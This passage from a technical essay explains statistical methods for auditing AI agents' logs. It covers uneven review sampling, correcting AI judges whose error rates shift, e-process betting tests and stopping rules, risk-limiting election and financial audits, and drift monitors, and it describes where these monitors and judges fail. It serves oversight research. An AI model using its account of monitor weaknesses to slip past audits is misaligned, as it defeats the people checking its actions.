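where f is the prediction for the item. Statisticians call this *augmented inverse-probability weighting*. Whatever the prediction is, the correction for an item averages y − f, so the prediction cancels and leaves y. The auditor must fix the prediction for an item without using the result of reviewing it.

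Suppose a broken judge predicts that all 100,000 actions break the rules, and the auditor reviews each action independently with probability 0.5%. The estimate starts at 100%, and each compliant action in the sample subtracts 0.2 percentage points. About 498 or 499 compliant actions bring it down to roughly 0.3%. The estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, because the number of reviews varies by chance and each compliant action reviewed changes the estimate so much. Ignoring the judge would give a standard error of 0.24 points.

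Even a fairly accurate judge can make the estimate worse, as in Choi and colleagues' experiment. Under uniform sampling, the variance is roughly proportional to the number of actions on which the prediction is wrong. Ignoring the judge amounts to predicting that no action fails, which is wrong for 295 actions. A judge that is 99% accurate makes 1,000 mistakes, so using its yes-or-no verdicts in this formula makes the variance 3.4 times as large. A judge that missed 95 of the failures and raised 100 false alarms would cut the variance by about a third.

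In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) combined this estimator with uneven review probabilities, which they call *active inference*. They showed that the best review probability for an action is proportional to the expected size of its prediction error, measured as the square root of the expected squared error. If the prediction for each action is the average failure rate of its stratum, this is Neyman allocation. A better predictor changes the allocation. For example, an action that will almost certainly fail rarely needs review if the predictor already predicts the failure.

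Zrnic and Candès tested the method on three datasets where they already knew the answers and could hide them until the method asked for them. They compared it with uniform sampling that used the same predictions, so the difference came only from the choice of reviews:

- In a survey about the messaging of the 2020 US presidential candidates, it needed about 25% fewer responses for the same precision.
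- In a study of how protein structure relates to a chemical modification, it saved 20–25%.
- In census data on age and income, it saved more than 60%.

They then repeated the survey experiment with a model trained on only ten responses. Choosing respondents by this model's uncertainty could give worse results than choosing them uniformly. When they retrained the model after every 100 new responses, adaptive sampling needed about 30–35% fewer responses than uniform sampling. Here most of the benefit came from learning during the audit, because the initial scores were poor.

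The main danger is that the model is wrong about an item but reports almost no uncertainty. That item then has a tiny review probability and therefore an enormous weight. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) describes this problem with GPT-4o's stated confidence in its labels for political bias, politeness and misinformation. Sampling in proportion to the model's stated uncertainty often gave wide, unstable confidence intervals.

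The proposed method mixes score-based and uniform sampling. The auditor first reviews a small batch, which counts towards the budget, to estimate how large the prediction errors are. They then pick the mixture with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for some inaccuracy in the error estimates. When the batch is small and these estimates are poor, the method stays close to uniform sampling, and it moves towards score-based sampling as they improve. In the experiments, it was essentially never worse than either pure approach. However, the mathematical guarantee applies only to large samples, and the result depends on how much inaccuracy the auditor allows for.

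Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, instead learn a smooth curve that converts uncertainty scores into review probabilities. In one example, they used chest X-rays to compare how common an enlarged heart is in older and younger patients. Their estimates were as precise as those from a uniform sample with nearly three times as many labels. Part of that gain came from using predictions in the estimates, so the choice of reviews accounts for only some of it.

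### Results from testing language models

AI evaluators face the same problem when they have thousands of test questions but can pay experts to grade only a few hundred answers. *Active testing* uses a second, usually cheaper model to predict which answers will be most informative to grade. This second model is the *surrogate*, and the model under test is the *target*.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, applied it to text classification, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and didn't update it afterwards. They then sampled inputs with probability proportional to the loss that the surrogate expected the target to incur, and used inverse-probability weights adjusted for drawing without replacement. (They call this weighted estimate LURE, the levelled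 unbiased risk estimator.)

The experiments covered four datasets, four versions of Llama 2 as the target, and budgets of up to 400 labels. Estimation error was typically 25–50% lower than with uniform sampling, with a median reduction of 32%. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a target with 70 billion.

The one clear failure was on a set of film-review sentences, and Berrada and colleagues traced it to a large number of wrong labels. A sentence that both models find easy has a low review probability, so it gets a large weight if it is reviewed. If its recorded label is wrong, the target appears to have made a confident error, and the estimator multiplies that error by the large weight. A reviewer who mistakenly marks a routine action as a failure would distort the estimate of the agent's failure rate in the same way.

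An auditor normally has only one sample and can't see how much the estimate would vary across repeated audits. Berrada and colleagues proposed estimating that variation by repeatedly resampling the weighted results. Their approximate 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the true value 88% of the time, so the method is a useful check but somewhat overstates the estimate's precision.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of weighting stopped working when models wrote out full answers. They adapted LURE into two versions with different measures of the surrogate's uncertainty, and neither beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. The surrogate often had low uncertainty on questions that were hard for the target, and the weights magnified those mismatches. Berrada's team and Liu's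 team studied different tasks and different measures of error, so their results don't contradict each other. The results suggest that individual weights need a surrogate whose uncertainty closely matches the target's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues replaced the individual weights with strata. Their surrogate answers each question ten times, and they measure how much the answers disagree in meaning. Questions with no disagreement form one stratum, and the rest form four more. The number of reviews in each stratum follows an approximate version of Neyman allocation:

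reviews ∝ stratum size × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75)

where p is the average share of the surrogate's ten answers that agree with its most common one. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the added 0.75 keeps the allocation cautious. No stratum can have a review rate more than 1.67 times another's, apart from rounding.

With 70 labels, the method's squared error was up to 28% lower than that of uniform sampling. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same precision, and 22.9% fewer on average. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 expert labels instead of 30.

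Liu and colleagues also calculated how much Neyman allocation would have reduced the squared error if each stratum's standard deviation had been known exactly. On one benchmark and pair of models, averaged over five budgets, the reduction was about 17%, compared with about 16% for their approximation and about 9% for proportional allocation. Their approximation was therefore nearly as good as it could be with those strata, and a larger gain would have required strata that separated easy questions from hard ones more sharply.

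### Correcting an AI judge

Evaluators of AI agents often have an AI judge grade every task, then use human labels to correct its verdicts. They measure the judge's error rates once, on a hand-labelled sample, and apply the same correction to every agent. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on each agent's work.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes in the original sample. A new agent fails on 20% of its tasks. Its records are much longer, and the judge catches only 45% of its failures while still flagging 5% of its successes. The judge therefore flags 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 13% of the agent's tasks. The standard correction subtracts the 5% false-alarm rate and divides by 0.90 − 0.05, which gives 9.4%. The evaluator would report less than half the true failure rate, and running the judge on more tasks would narrow the confidence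 interval without correcting the error.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) cites an earlier analysis where three judges had a similar problem with web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84–88% of successful runs among the shortest third of records, but only 18–48% among the longest. Length may not have caused the whole drop, since longer tasks can differ in other ways.

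Ameur and colleagues built a partly simulated benchmark with four agents and ran it 250 times to see how much a reused correction could distort a comparison. The reused correction was biased by up to 24.5 percentage points. Its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly.

Simulated human reviewers then checked a random sample of each agent's tasks, and augmented weighting combined their reviews with predictions. The largest bias was below 0.003, and the intervals contained the true rate about 94% of the time with uniform reviews and 95% with reviews directed by uncertainty. Random reviews were still needed after a richer correction that used separate error rates for 48 kinds of task. Even with 4,800 calibration labels, that correction had an average error of 0.077, while reviewing a random 12% of the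 agent's tasks gave errors of 0.018–0.020.

Almost all of this improvement came from choosing reviews at random with known probabilities. Uniform sampling had a variance only 7.7% above the theoretical optimum, so even a perfect allocation could have reduced it only slightly. In practice, an auditor has to learn the allocation from a first wave of reviews. The variance with a learned allocation was still 7.6% above the optimum with 20,000 tasks, and 1.8% above it with 500,000. These results depend on how the simulation distributes uncertainty across tasks, and Ameur and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on live agents and judges.

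Ao and colleagues reported larger gains on a different problem, finding the best of several ways to run a service. Their algorithm, PP-LUCB, collects a cheap score from an AI judge for every case and has humans audit some of them, with more audits where the judge and the human are likely to disagree. It stops once one option is clearly ahead, which requires confidence limits that stay valid under repeated checking.

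In simulations with four options, where a human audit cost 20 times as much as an AI score, this allocation cut the total cost by 48–50% compared with auditing at a uniform rate. In a separate simulation, the variance in judge error was five times as high for half of the cases as for the other half. The best rule is to audit the noisier half √5 (about 2.24) times as often. An auditor who knew the variances saved 21.2% of the cost, but one who had to learn them saved only 7.8%.

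The method also needs options that differ enough to detect. In all 40 trials, it identified the best of three set-ups for sorting customer-support tickets. But in a comparison of six language models, it identified the best one in only 32% of trials, because the leading models were close and the judge's preferences differed from people's.

### When uneven sampling is worth it

The size of the possible gain depends on how much the standard deviation varies across the log. Compared with proportional allocation over the same strata, the lowest variance that Neyman allocation can reach is

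(average σ)² ÷ average of σ²

where each average gives every item equal weight. If every stratum has the same standard deviation, this ratio is 1 and there is nothing to gain. Two equally large strata that fail 10% and 30% of the time have standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.46, and the best allocation reduces the variance by only 4%. That is why a score that clearly separates better items from worse ones can still save few reviews. In the agent's log, the standard deviations differ by a factor of six and the gain over proportional allocation is 45%.

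Uneven sampling is most likely to produce large gains when failures or costs are concentrated in a small part of the log that the auditor can identify in advance. It is riskier when the auditor has little evidence about where the uncertainty is, and the risk grows as the allocation favours some items more strongly.

Learning the allocation during the audit can go wrong when failures are rare. Suppose the auditor of the agent's log spends the first 100 reviews on 50 high-risk actions (payments and deletions) and 50 routine ones. The routine sample has a 95% chance of containing no failures, which would make its estimated standard deviation zero. Neyman allocation would then assign all 400 remaining reviews to high-risk actions, and the auditor would never discover that the estimate was wrong.

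A *minimum review probability* prevents this. If every action must have at least a 0.25% chance of review, half the uniform rate, the routine stratum gets at least 238 of the 500 reviews, leaving up to 262 for high-risk actions. An auditor who used all 262 would expect to find about 11 failures, compared with 18 under the 450/50 split. The variance would be 29% lower than under uniform sampling if the failure rates were as described. If the risk label were worthless, the variance would be 1.9 times that of uniform sampling, compared with nine times under the 450/50 split. In general, a minimum of half the uniform rate limits the variance to about twice that of uniform sampling, however bad the risk scores are.

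A floor of 0.25% limits the weight of any one failure to 400, compared with 1,900 for a routine failure under the 450/50 split. Ao and colleagues recommend a floor within every identifiable segment, such as each language or type of customer, because an organisation can meet an overall audit target without ever auditing one of them. A very low floor saves reviews in each segment but may prolong the whole audit. In their worst-case bound on the total cost, the term for uncertainty about the judge's errors grows as 1/π_min², where π_min is the floor, so halving the floor quadruples that term.

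## Reading results as they arrive and deciding when to stop

An adaptive auditor sees results during the audit and may decide when to stop because of them. Two failures in the first seven reviews may seem enough to stop, while a result just short of the test's threshold may tempt the auditor to add another hundred reviews. Either choice invalidates the error rates of ordinary tests, which are calculated for a number of reviews fixed in advance.

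### Why repeated checking breaks ordinary tests

Suppose exactly 1% of the agent's actions break the rules, so the operator's claim of "under 1%" is false. An auditor who reviews 299 random actions and passes the agent only if none of them break the rules will wrongly pass it 5% of the time.

Now suppose the auditor finds a failure and decides to continue. The ordinary formula also supports the claim after one failure in 473 reviews or two in 628, so the auditor extends the audit to 473 reviews and, if the agent still doesn't pass, to 628. Each test has a 5% error rate on its own, but the agent now has three chances to pass, which raises the chance of wrongly passing it to about 9%. With no limit on extensions, that chance would reach 100%. Zhou and colleagues point out this problem for any test whose result the auditor checks continuously.

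In their work on correcting AI judges, Ameur and colleagues also measured how repeated checking affects confidence intervals. They simulated 200 audits and recalculated a nominal 95% interval after every episode, up to 3,000 episodes. The interval contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A *confidence sequence*, which is a series of intervals designed to be correct at all checks simultaneously, did so in 99.5%. In exchange, its intervals were wider on average at the end.

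Monitoring systems have the same problem. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested ways of detecting changes in pipelines that use AI models to evaluate other models. One method, which the paper describes as the industry default, repeated a standard test on a rolling window of results after every new observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another, while an e-process raised them on 3%.

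### An e-process as a bet

An *e-process* is a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis. It stays valid no matter how often the auditor checks it or when the audit stops. The easiest way to build one is to imagine betting against the hypothesis, starting with $1.

Suppose the hypothesis is that at most 1% of actions fail, and the auditor suspects that the rate is nearer 5%. After each random review, the auditor multiplies the stake by the probability of the result at a 5% rate, divided by its probability at a 1% rate:

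- A failure multiplies the stake by 0.05/0.01 = 5.
- A clean review multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

If the true failure rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the auditor loses money on average. A large stake is therefore evidence that more than 1% of actions fail.

For a 5% error rate, the auditor rejects the hypothesis when the stake reaches $20. Two failures in seven reviews are enough, because 5² × 0.9596⁵ is about 20.3. Two in eight reviews give only 19.5, so the auditor has to continue. A third failure is then enough if it comes by the 47th review.

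The threshold comes from *Ville's inequality*. If M is the stake and the hypothesis is true, then

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

where α is the error rate the auditor will accept. *Efficient Weighting Schemes for Auditing Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2024) explains this with a gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt. If every game is fair or unfavourable, the gambler's fortune has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. To see why, imagine many such gamblers who all stop at $20. Their average fortune can't exceed $1, but it would if more than one in 20 of them reached $20.

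Optional stopping is safe because the guarantee covers the chance that the stake ever reaches $20, not just its value at a planned end point. The auditor can check the stake after every review, stop early, or extend the audit beyond the original budget. They can also change the size of the bet, as long as they set it before seeing the next result. A stake that stays below $20 doesn't show that the hypothesis is true, because the auditor may have bet badly or done too few reviews.

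To support the claim that fewer than 1% of actions fail, the auditor must bet against the hypothesis that at least 1% fail. Clean reviews now increase the stake, but slowly. The boldest bet puts the whole stake on every review being clean, so each clean review multiplies the stake by 1/0.99 and a single failure reduces it to zero. The stake reaches $20 after 299 clean reviews, the same number as in the ordinary test.

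A more cautious bet uses an expected failure rate of 0.3%. Each clean review then multiplies the stake by about 1.007, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3, so the auditor can recover from a failure.

| Failures found | Reviews needed if fixed in advance | Boldest bet | Bet on a 0.3% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 299 | 426 |
| 1 | 473 | Cannot pass | 598 |
| 2 | 628 | Cannot pass | 769 |

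The first column assumes that the auditor chose one row before starting, while the last allows them to use whichever row turns out to apply. This flexibility makes the audit less likely to support a true claim. With 500 reviews, a fixed audit would support the operator's true claim in about 57% of runs, compared with 41% for the boldest bet and 28% for the cautious one. The cautious bet is useful mainly when the auditor can get more reviews, because at the log's true failure rate, its stake would take about 860 reviews to reach $20 if it grew at its average pace.

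The e-process also has to match the claim. Two failures in seven randomly chosen payments and deletions are evidence against that group of actions, not against the agent's average across all actions. To test the average while reviewing risky actions more often, the auditor has to weight the results by their review probabilities. Ameur and colleagues do this with an e-process whose bets must be smaller than the minimum review probability, because a larger bet could push the stake below zero. Evidence therefore also accumulates more slowly when that minimum is very low.

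### Risk-limiting audits of elections

Election officials have used sequential tests to decide how many paper ballots to count by hand. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they keep counting until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won, or until they have counted every ballot. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct an incorrect result. With a limit of 5%, if the reported result is incorrect, the audit has at least a 95% chance of reaching a full hand count, which corrects it.

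The audit starts from the hypothesis that the reported winner did not win. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) counts a vote for the reported winner as 1, a vote for the loser as 0 and an invalid ballot as ½. The reported winner won if the average over all ballots is above ½, so the audit tests the hypothesis that the average is ½ or less.

Suppose the reported winner has 54% of the votes and there are no invalid ballots. The auditor can multiply the stake by 1.08 for each sampled vote for the winner and by 0.92 for each vote for the loser. This bet is fair in a tie and unfavourable if the reported winner lost. If the reported share is right, the stake reaches $20 after about 935 ballots at its average pace. The number of ballots needed depends heavily on the margin of victory. With a reported share of 60%, the multipliers become 1.2 and 0.8, and about 150 ballots are enough.

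Officials can also stop sampling at any point and count every ballot, as Waudby-Smith and colleagues note, because a full count can't raise the risk of keeping a wrong result. This assumes the paper record is complete and trustworthy. If someone has removed or altered ballots, a full hand count may be wrong too.

*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) reports the first four risk-limiting audits, from three counties in 2008. It contrasts them with audits designed to have a high chance of finding at least one error if the outcome is wrong. Hand counts of paper ballots nearly always find a few discrepancies, so audits of the second kind also need a rule for what to do after finding one. Many state laws at the time required officials to count a fixed percentage of precincts and then stop, whatever they found.

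The four audits had a risk limit of 25%, since the team mainly wanted to learn whether the method was practical. For a school tax measure in Marin County, the team made worst-case assumptions about the provisional ballots and one tiny batch. Under those assumptions, any one of the other 16 batches could have held enough errors to change the outcome. Officials hand-counted six of the eight polling-place batches and six of the eight postal batches, chosen at random. If exactly one batch was bad, they had a 2 in 8 chance of missing it, which equals the 25% limit. They found no discrepancy large enough to matter, so they stopped after counting 74% of the ballots. A later audit of a county-wide measure with a wider margin required counting only 3% of the ballots.

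AI auditors can copy the stopping rule more easily than the full count. They might be able to afford to read all 5,000 payments and deletions in the agent's log, but probably not all 100,000 actions. If an audit runs out of money before the stake reaches its threshold, the operator's claim remains unsupported. To get the same protection as an election audit, someone would have to commit beforehand to a safe response, such as withdrawing the agent's access to payments.

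### Combining strata and adding targeted batches

Stratified audits are harder to evaluate because errors could be split among the strata in many ways. Suppose a candidate won by 10,000 votes across two groups of counties. The result is wrong if errors overstated that margin by at least 10,000 votes, whether that means 10,000 in one group and none in the other, 5,000 in each, or any other split.

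*Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) describes an audit that combines evidence from separate strata to test every way that error could be split among them. The audit stops only if every split that would make the outcome incorrect is implausible. If officials want to enlarge the samples in steps, they must use sequential tests within each stratum or adjust the risk limit for the repeated checks. Otherwise the true risk can be much higher than the stated one.

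The method lets each stratum use the best check available. In Colorado, counties with about 98% of the voters had machines that recorded how they had interpreted each ballot, so auditors could compare individual ballots with those records. In the other counties, auditors could only sample votes. Stratification meant the whole state didn't have to use the weaker check.

The measured risk also depends on how the auditor combines the evidence. A 2018 pilot in Kalamazoo, Michigan, used SUITE and measured a risk of 3.7%. When Stark (2023) applied a newer method, ONEAudit, to the same data, the measured risk was 2%. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) extends the betting approach to elections with many seats. It multiplies the stakes from separate seats to test whether every reported result in a set of seats is wrong.

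The election guidance *Best Practices* recommends a limited number of extra samples chosen by candidates, parties or officials. They might pick places that had major problems on election day, or where the results differed sharply from past voting. Because these batches aren't chosen at random, the auditor can't treat clean ones as representative of the rest. But a hand count shows how much error each chosen batch contains, so the auditor can then test whether the remaining batches could hold enough error to change the outcome. According to Hall and colleagues, conditioning on earlier findings in this way lets auditors treat targeted batches rigorously and can make an audit more efficient.

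Auditors can also concentrate the random sample by assuming the worst about batches they don't sample. In Yolo County, the team set aside 11 small batches and treated them as if they contained as many errors as possible. These assumed errors totaled only 0.04% of the margin. The team could then draw its whole sample from the other 103 batches, where a large error was more likely. The same approach wouldn't work for the agent's log, because assuming that every routine action failed would immediately make the operator's claim fail.

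In Santa Cruz County, the team gave batches that could hold larger errors a higher chance of selection. The sample contained 7,105 ballots, whereas a simple random sample of batches would have needed about 13,000.

### Extending the method to financial records

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts this approach to estimate what fraction of a company's recorded money is misstated. The auditor chooses a precision and an error rate, such as an interval at most five percentage points wide with 95% confidence, and reviews transactions until the interval is that narrow.

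The method in effect places a separate series of bets against each possible value of the misstated share, one against 1%, another against 2%, and so on. Once the stake against a value reaches $20, the auditor removes that value from the interval. The stake against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the interval can shrink after each review without losing its guarantee.

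An auditor can rule out some answers without statistics. The method assumes that a transaction can't be wrong by more than its recorded value, so once the auditor has reviewed transactions that make up 95% of the recorded value, the rest can add at most five percentage points to the misstated share. The auditor could therefore reach this precision with certainty by reviewing transactions from largest to smallest. Random sampling can finish much earlier if the auditor accepts a small risk of error.

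When they have no predictions, Shekhar and colleagues sample transactions in proportion to recorded value, as in monetary-unit sampling. This gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling in all four of their simulated comparisons, and the difference was largest when a few transactions accounted for most of the money. When uniform sampling was used without the logical limits from the transactions already reviewed, the auditor had to check every transaction to reach the target.

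An AI system that predicts the misstated share of each transaction can guide which transactions an auditor samples, if its predictions are accurate enough. The ideal probability of selecting a transaction is proportional to the amount of money misstated in it, which the auditor estimates by multiplying the recorded value by the predicted share. In simulations where every prediction was within 10% of the truth, this method needed fewer reviews than sampling by recorded value alone.

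But the auditor has to know a limit on the prediction errors before using this method. Otherwise, a large misstatement that the AI system missed could receive an enormous weight. A model trained on other companies' records can't provide such a limit for a new company.

When no limit is available, the auditor can continue to sample by value and use the predictions only to reduce noise. If larger predicted errors have so far gone with larger real ones, and the next transaction drawn has an unusually high prediction, the auditor expects its error to be high too and adjusts for that before placing the bets. Earlier reviews determine the size of the adjustment, which shrinks towards zero if the predictions turn out to be unrelated to the real errors, so useless predictions have little effect on the audit. In simulations with 200 transactions, highly correlated predictions saved many reviews, and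 the savings shrank as the correlation fell.

### Testing whether any group fails

Election and financial audits estimate or test a total. Zhou and colleagues instead test whether an AI system meets a minimum standard in every group of inputs above a certain size (a group-floor claim). The auditor can choose a different group for each review, based on everything found so far.

The framework has two null hypotheses. The *model's null* is that no sufficiently large group falls below the standard. If the auditor rejects it, the system has a failure mode. The *auditor's null* is that, within a set number of reviews, the auditor's search will settle on groups that fall below the standard and stay there. If the auditor rejects it, the system has passed that particular audit.

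For the agent, the standard could be that at most 1% of actions fail in any group that makes up at least 5% of the log. The auditor picks a group, draws a random action from it, and places the earlier bet, where a failure multiplies the stake by 5 and a clean review multiplies it by 0.96. If the agent meets the standard, every group the auditor could choose has a failure rate of at most 1%. Every bet is then fair or unfavourable, so the auditor can search for failures without increasing the false-alarm rate. In payments and deletions, where 4% of actions fail, the stake growing at its average rate would reach $20 after about 120 reviews.

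A fixed bet works less well when the auditor doesn't know the failure rate or needs time to find the right group. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested two improvements. One sets each bet using the failure rate estimated from earlier reviews. The other divides the initial $1 among bets that start at different times, so that losses during the search don't use up the whole stake.

The second improvement can make a large difference. After 300 clean reviews, a single running bet would be worth about four millionths of a dollar and would need ten failures in a row to reach $20. If the auditor had instead divided the $1 equally among 500 possible starting points, four in a row would be enough.

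### Why passing takes longer than failing

The auditor can reject the model's null at any point, but generally has to wait until the budget is spent to reject the auditor's null. Suppose the auditor has 40 reviews in which to find a failing group, and the first 39 all come from groups that perform well. The search could still move to a failing group at review 40, and the first 39 reviews would look the same if it were never going to find one. Zhou and colleagues proved that, before the budget is spent, any valid test's chance of correctly passing the system is no higher than its permitted error rate.

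From that point, the auditor bets that the groups selected by the search do meet the standard. Good results increase the stake, and the system passes if it reaches $20. The two null hypotheses can't both be true, so the auditor can run both tests without correcting for an extra chance of a false alarm. The reviews don't have to stop at 40, and the search can keep changing. Zhou and colleagues suggest setting the budget according to how much is at risk, or to the number of cases a typical user might try.

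The standard sets a minimum number of further reviews needed to pass. If a group must be right at least 85% of the time, each success can multiply the stake by at most 1/0.85, so passing takes at least 19 successes. Passing the agent's 99% standard takes at least 299. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached conclusions from as few as 20 cases, but this is realistic only when the standard is lenient or the failure is large.

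Passing certifies the whole system only if the search is good enough. Zhou and colleagues call a search *asymptotically consistent* if, given enough reviews, it will settle on a failing group whenever one exists. With such a search, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, and rejecting the auditor's null shows that no failing group exists. A search can meet this condition by continuing to explore while it learns where failures occur. However, no finite budget provides the full guarantee. An auditor who reviews only routine actions could pass the agent without learning anything about its payments.

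### Results from science questions and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues tested this on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using simulated right and wrong answers. Biology and physics met the 85% accuracy standard in all four versions. Chemistry met it in one version and fell short in the other three, with accuracy of 25–40% in the worst and 60–77% in the mildest. Each audit could use up to 250 reviews, with a budget of 40 before the test of the auditor's null hypothesis began. The team ran 100 simulations of each setting.

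The adaptive auditor did not know the subject labels. It trained small neural networks on the text of the questions and retrained them after every review. When the networks predicted that any group was below the standard, the auditor sampled from the group with the worst prediction. Otherwise, it explored. Combining this search with both improvements to the betting gave the most power to detect the failures.

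The fixed alternatives either sampled evenly across known groups or used a model trained on 30 extra answers and never updated. Both had much less power, because a fixed plan keeps reviewing groups that perform well, and their good results offset the failures found elsewhere. These audits often rejected the auditor's null and so passed systems with a real failure mode. The statistics were correct, because the systems had passed those particular audits, but a reader could easily have taken the result as proof that the systems were reliable.

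An auditor who already knew the failing group could reject the model's null hypothesis after 15–25 reviews, fewer than any adaptive search needed. When no group failed, every method usually passed the system, but the better searches needed many more reviews. They kept finding the weakest groups, where good results were less frequent and evidence for passing accumulated more slowly.

The second experiment used a real AI system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from hospital notes. Human experts had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, above the 83% standard, but agreement fell below that standard in 11 categories. Agreement on which patients were high priority was only 58%.

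The adaptive auditor learned from the text alone to concentrate on the weak categories. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84. The same combination of betting improvements again had the most power and needed the fewest reviews, except for an auditor that had been told where the system performed badly. An automated auditor did all the searching in these experiments, so the results don't show how well human experts would do with the same tests.

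### Fairness and changes in behaviour

An auditor can also use betting to test whether a system treats two groups equally. Suppose the auditor repeatedly draws one random loan applicant from group A and one from group B, and looks at pairs in which the system refused only one of them. If the groups have the same refusal rate, the refused applicant is equally likely to come from either. The auditor could multiply the stake by 1.4 when the refused applicant is from B and by 0.6 when the refused applicant is from A. If the refused applicant is from B in 70% of these pairs, the stake, growing at its average rate, reaches $20 after about 36 pairs. The auditor can stop then, or keep monitoring the system for as long as it is in use. Different refusal rates don't prove discrimination on their own, because the groups may differ in ways that properly affect the decision.

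A test for changes over time starts from the hypothesis that the system still behaves as it did before. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses an e-process to test whether a deployed model's stated probabilities still match how often it is right. Each new result multiplies the running evidence, and the monitor raises an alarm when that evidence reaches 1/α. Because a change could come at any time, the monitor must be able to accumulate evidence from a recent starting point, so that months of earlier good results don't offset evidence of the change.

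*Who Drifted* shows that such a monitor can detect changes without constant false alarms. Its e-process detected 97% of each of three kinds of change on one dataset and 83–100% on another. The repeated ordinary test looked faster, partly because in 16 of 60 runs on one dataset and 10 of 60 on the other it raised the alarm before the change happened. A third method, adjusted in advance to limit false alarms, missed a subtle change in which the judge became more lenient.

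### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if the bets are fair or unfavourable when the hypothesis is true. Ameur and colleagues' version requires an unchanged agent, independently drawn tasks, and known review probabilities. If the operator updates the agent halfway through, the early results describe a different system. Tasks in related clusters break the independence assumption, as does drawing without replacement from a small benchmark unless the method allows for it. The election and financial methods allow for it by recalculating, after each draw, what the remaining items would have to contain if the hypothesis were true.

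In a group-floor audit, the auditor can choose any group but must then draw cases from it at random. Someone who hand-picks the most suspicious payments may find many failures even if every large group meets the standard. The same problem arises when an AI model writes the test cases, because they may not represent the group. Zhou and colleagues advise describing such an audit in terms of how the cases were generated. A failure found this way is still real, but it may affect a smaller share of use than the claim covers.

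Reviewer mistakes matter more when an audit can end early. If a reviewer wrongly marks two clean actions as failures in the first seven reviews, that is enough to reject a true claim that at most 1% of actions are failures. A second reviewer should therefore confirm the failures before the auditor stops.

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) showed that a monitor can raise far more false alarms than its guarantee allows when its assumptions fail. They applied a betting monitor to systems that continually correct forecasts, using five real datasets that included weather, traffic and electricity use. The guarantee required the monitored scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. At a 5% error rate, at most about 7 of the 135 runs on uncorrupted data should have produced any alarm, but all 135 did.

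The real data may have contained genuine changes, so Han and Qu also ran controls. When they fed the monitor artificial scores that were exchangeable, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. They then gave artificial data with no change in it to the complete system, whose own corrections produced the scores, and it raised alarms in all 60 runs. So the betting calculation alone was not enough to cause the problem. The complete system's scores were not exchangeable, although Han and Qu could not tell from this control which part of the system was responsible. One source of dependence was built into the set-up, because consecutive forecasts covered almost the same period, which tends to make neighbouring scores similar.

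The false alarms did damage because each one triggered an automatic response. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms made the system's error about 12 times as large as it would have been without the monitor. Switching to another type of betting detector didn't help, since it also raised alarms in all 135 runs. Han and Qu recommend testing the exact monitor on data known to be clean, for as long as it will run in practice, and reporting how many alarms it raises.

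An auditor can avoid much of this problem by drawing actions at random from the agent's completed log. Neighbouring actions may come from the same task and fail together, but the random draws are independent of that order. A monitor that reads actions live, in sequence, lacks this protection and needs either evidence that earlier actions don't help predict later failures or a hypothesis that limits the failure rate at every step, whatever has happened before.

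## Directing software tests at a property

The auditor of the agent's log chooses among actions that have already happened. A tester who can run the software can also create new cases, which is especially useful for testing a claim that something never happens. But most programs have far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so the tester still has to decide how to use a limited number of tests.

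### Property-based testing

In *property-based testing*, the tester writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates random inputs and checks the rule on each one.

Suppose the agent's payments go through a program that enforces a daily limit of $10,000. It takes the day's payments in order and approves each one that keeps the approved total at or below the limit. The programmer forgot that the bank charges a $1 fee per payment. The tester's rule is that no more than $10,000, including fees, leaves the account in a day.

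The tester also needs a *generator* to produce the random inputs. If it makes lists of ten payments, each between $1 and $1,000, a typical list adds up to about $5,000. The rule fails only when the ten payments total at least $9,991, which has about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of happening, so the tester could run millions of tests without finding the fault. With 30 payments per list, most lists would reach the limit, and the fault would probably appear within a few dozen tests.

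Tjoa, Garg and colleagues (2025) say in *Tuning Random Generators* that choosing a good generator by hand is tedious. Their method automatically sets the generator's probabilities to suit a goal the tester specifies. It does this before testing starts, so the tests aren't adaptive.

*Targeted* property-based testing does adapt. After each test, the tool calculates a number that shows how close the program came to breaking the rule, and uses it to choose the next input. PropEr, a testing tool for the Erlang programming language, lets the tester choose this number and whether to maximise or minimise it. For the payment program, the tester would maximise the money leaving the account:

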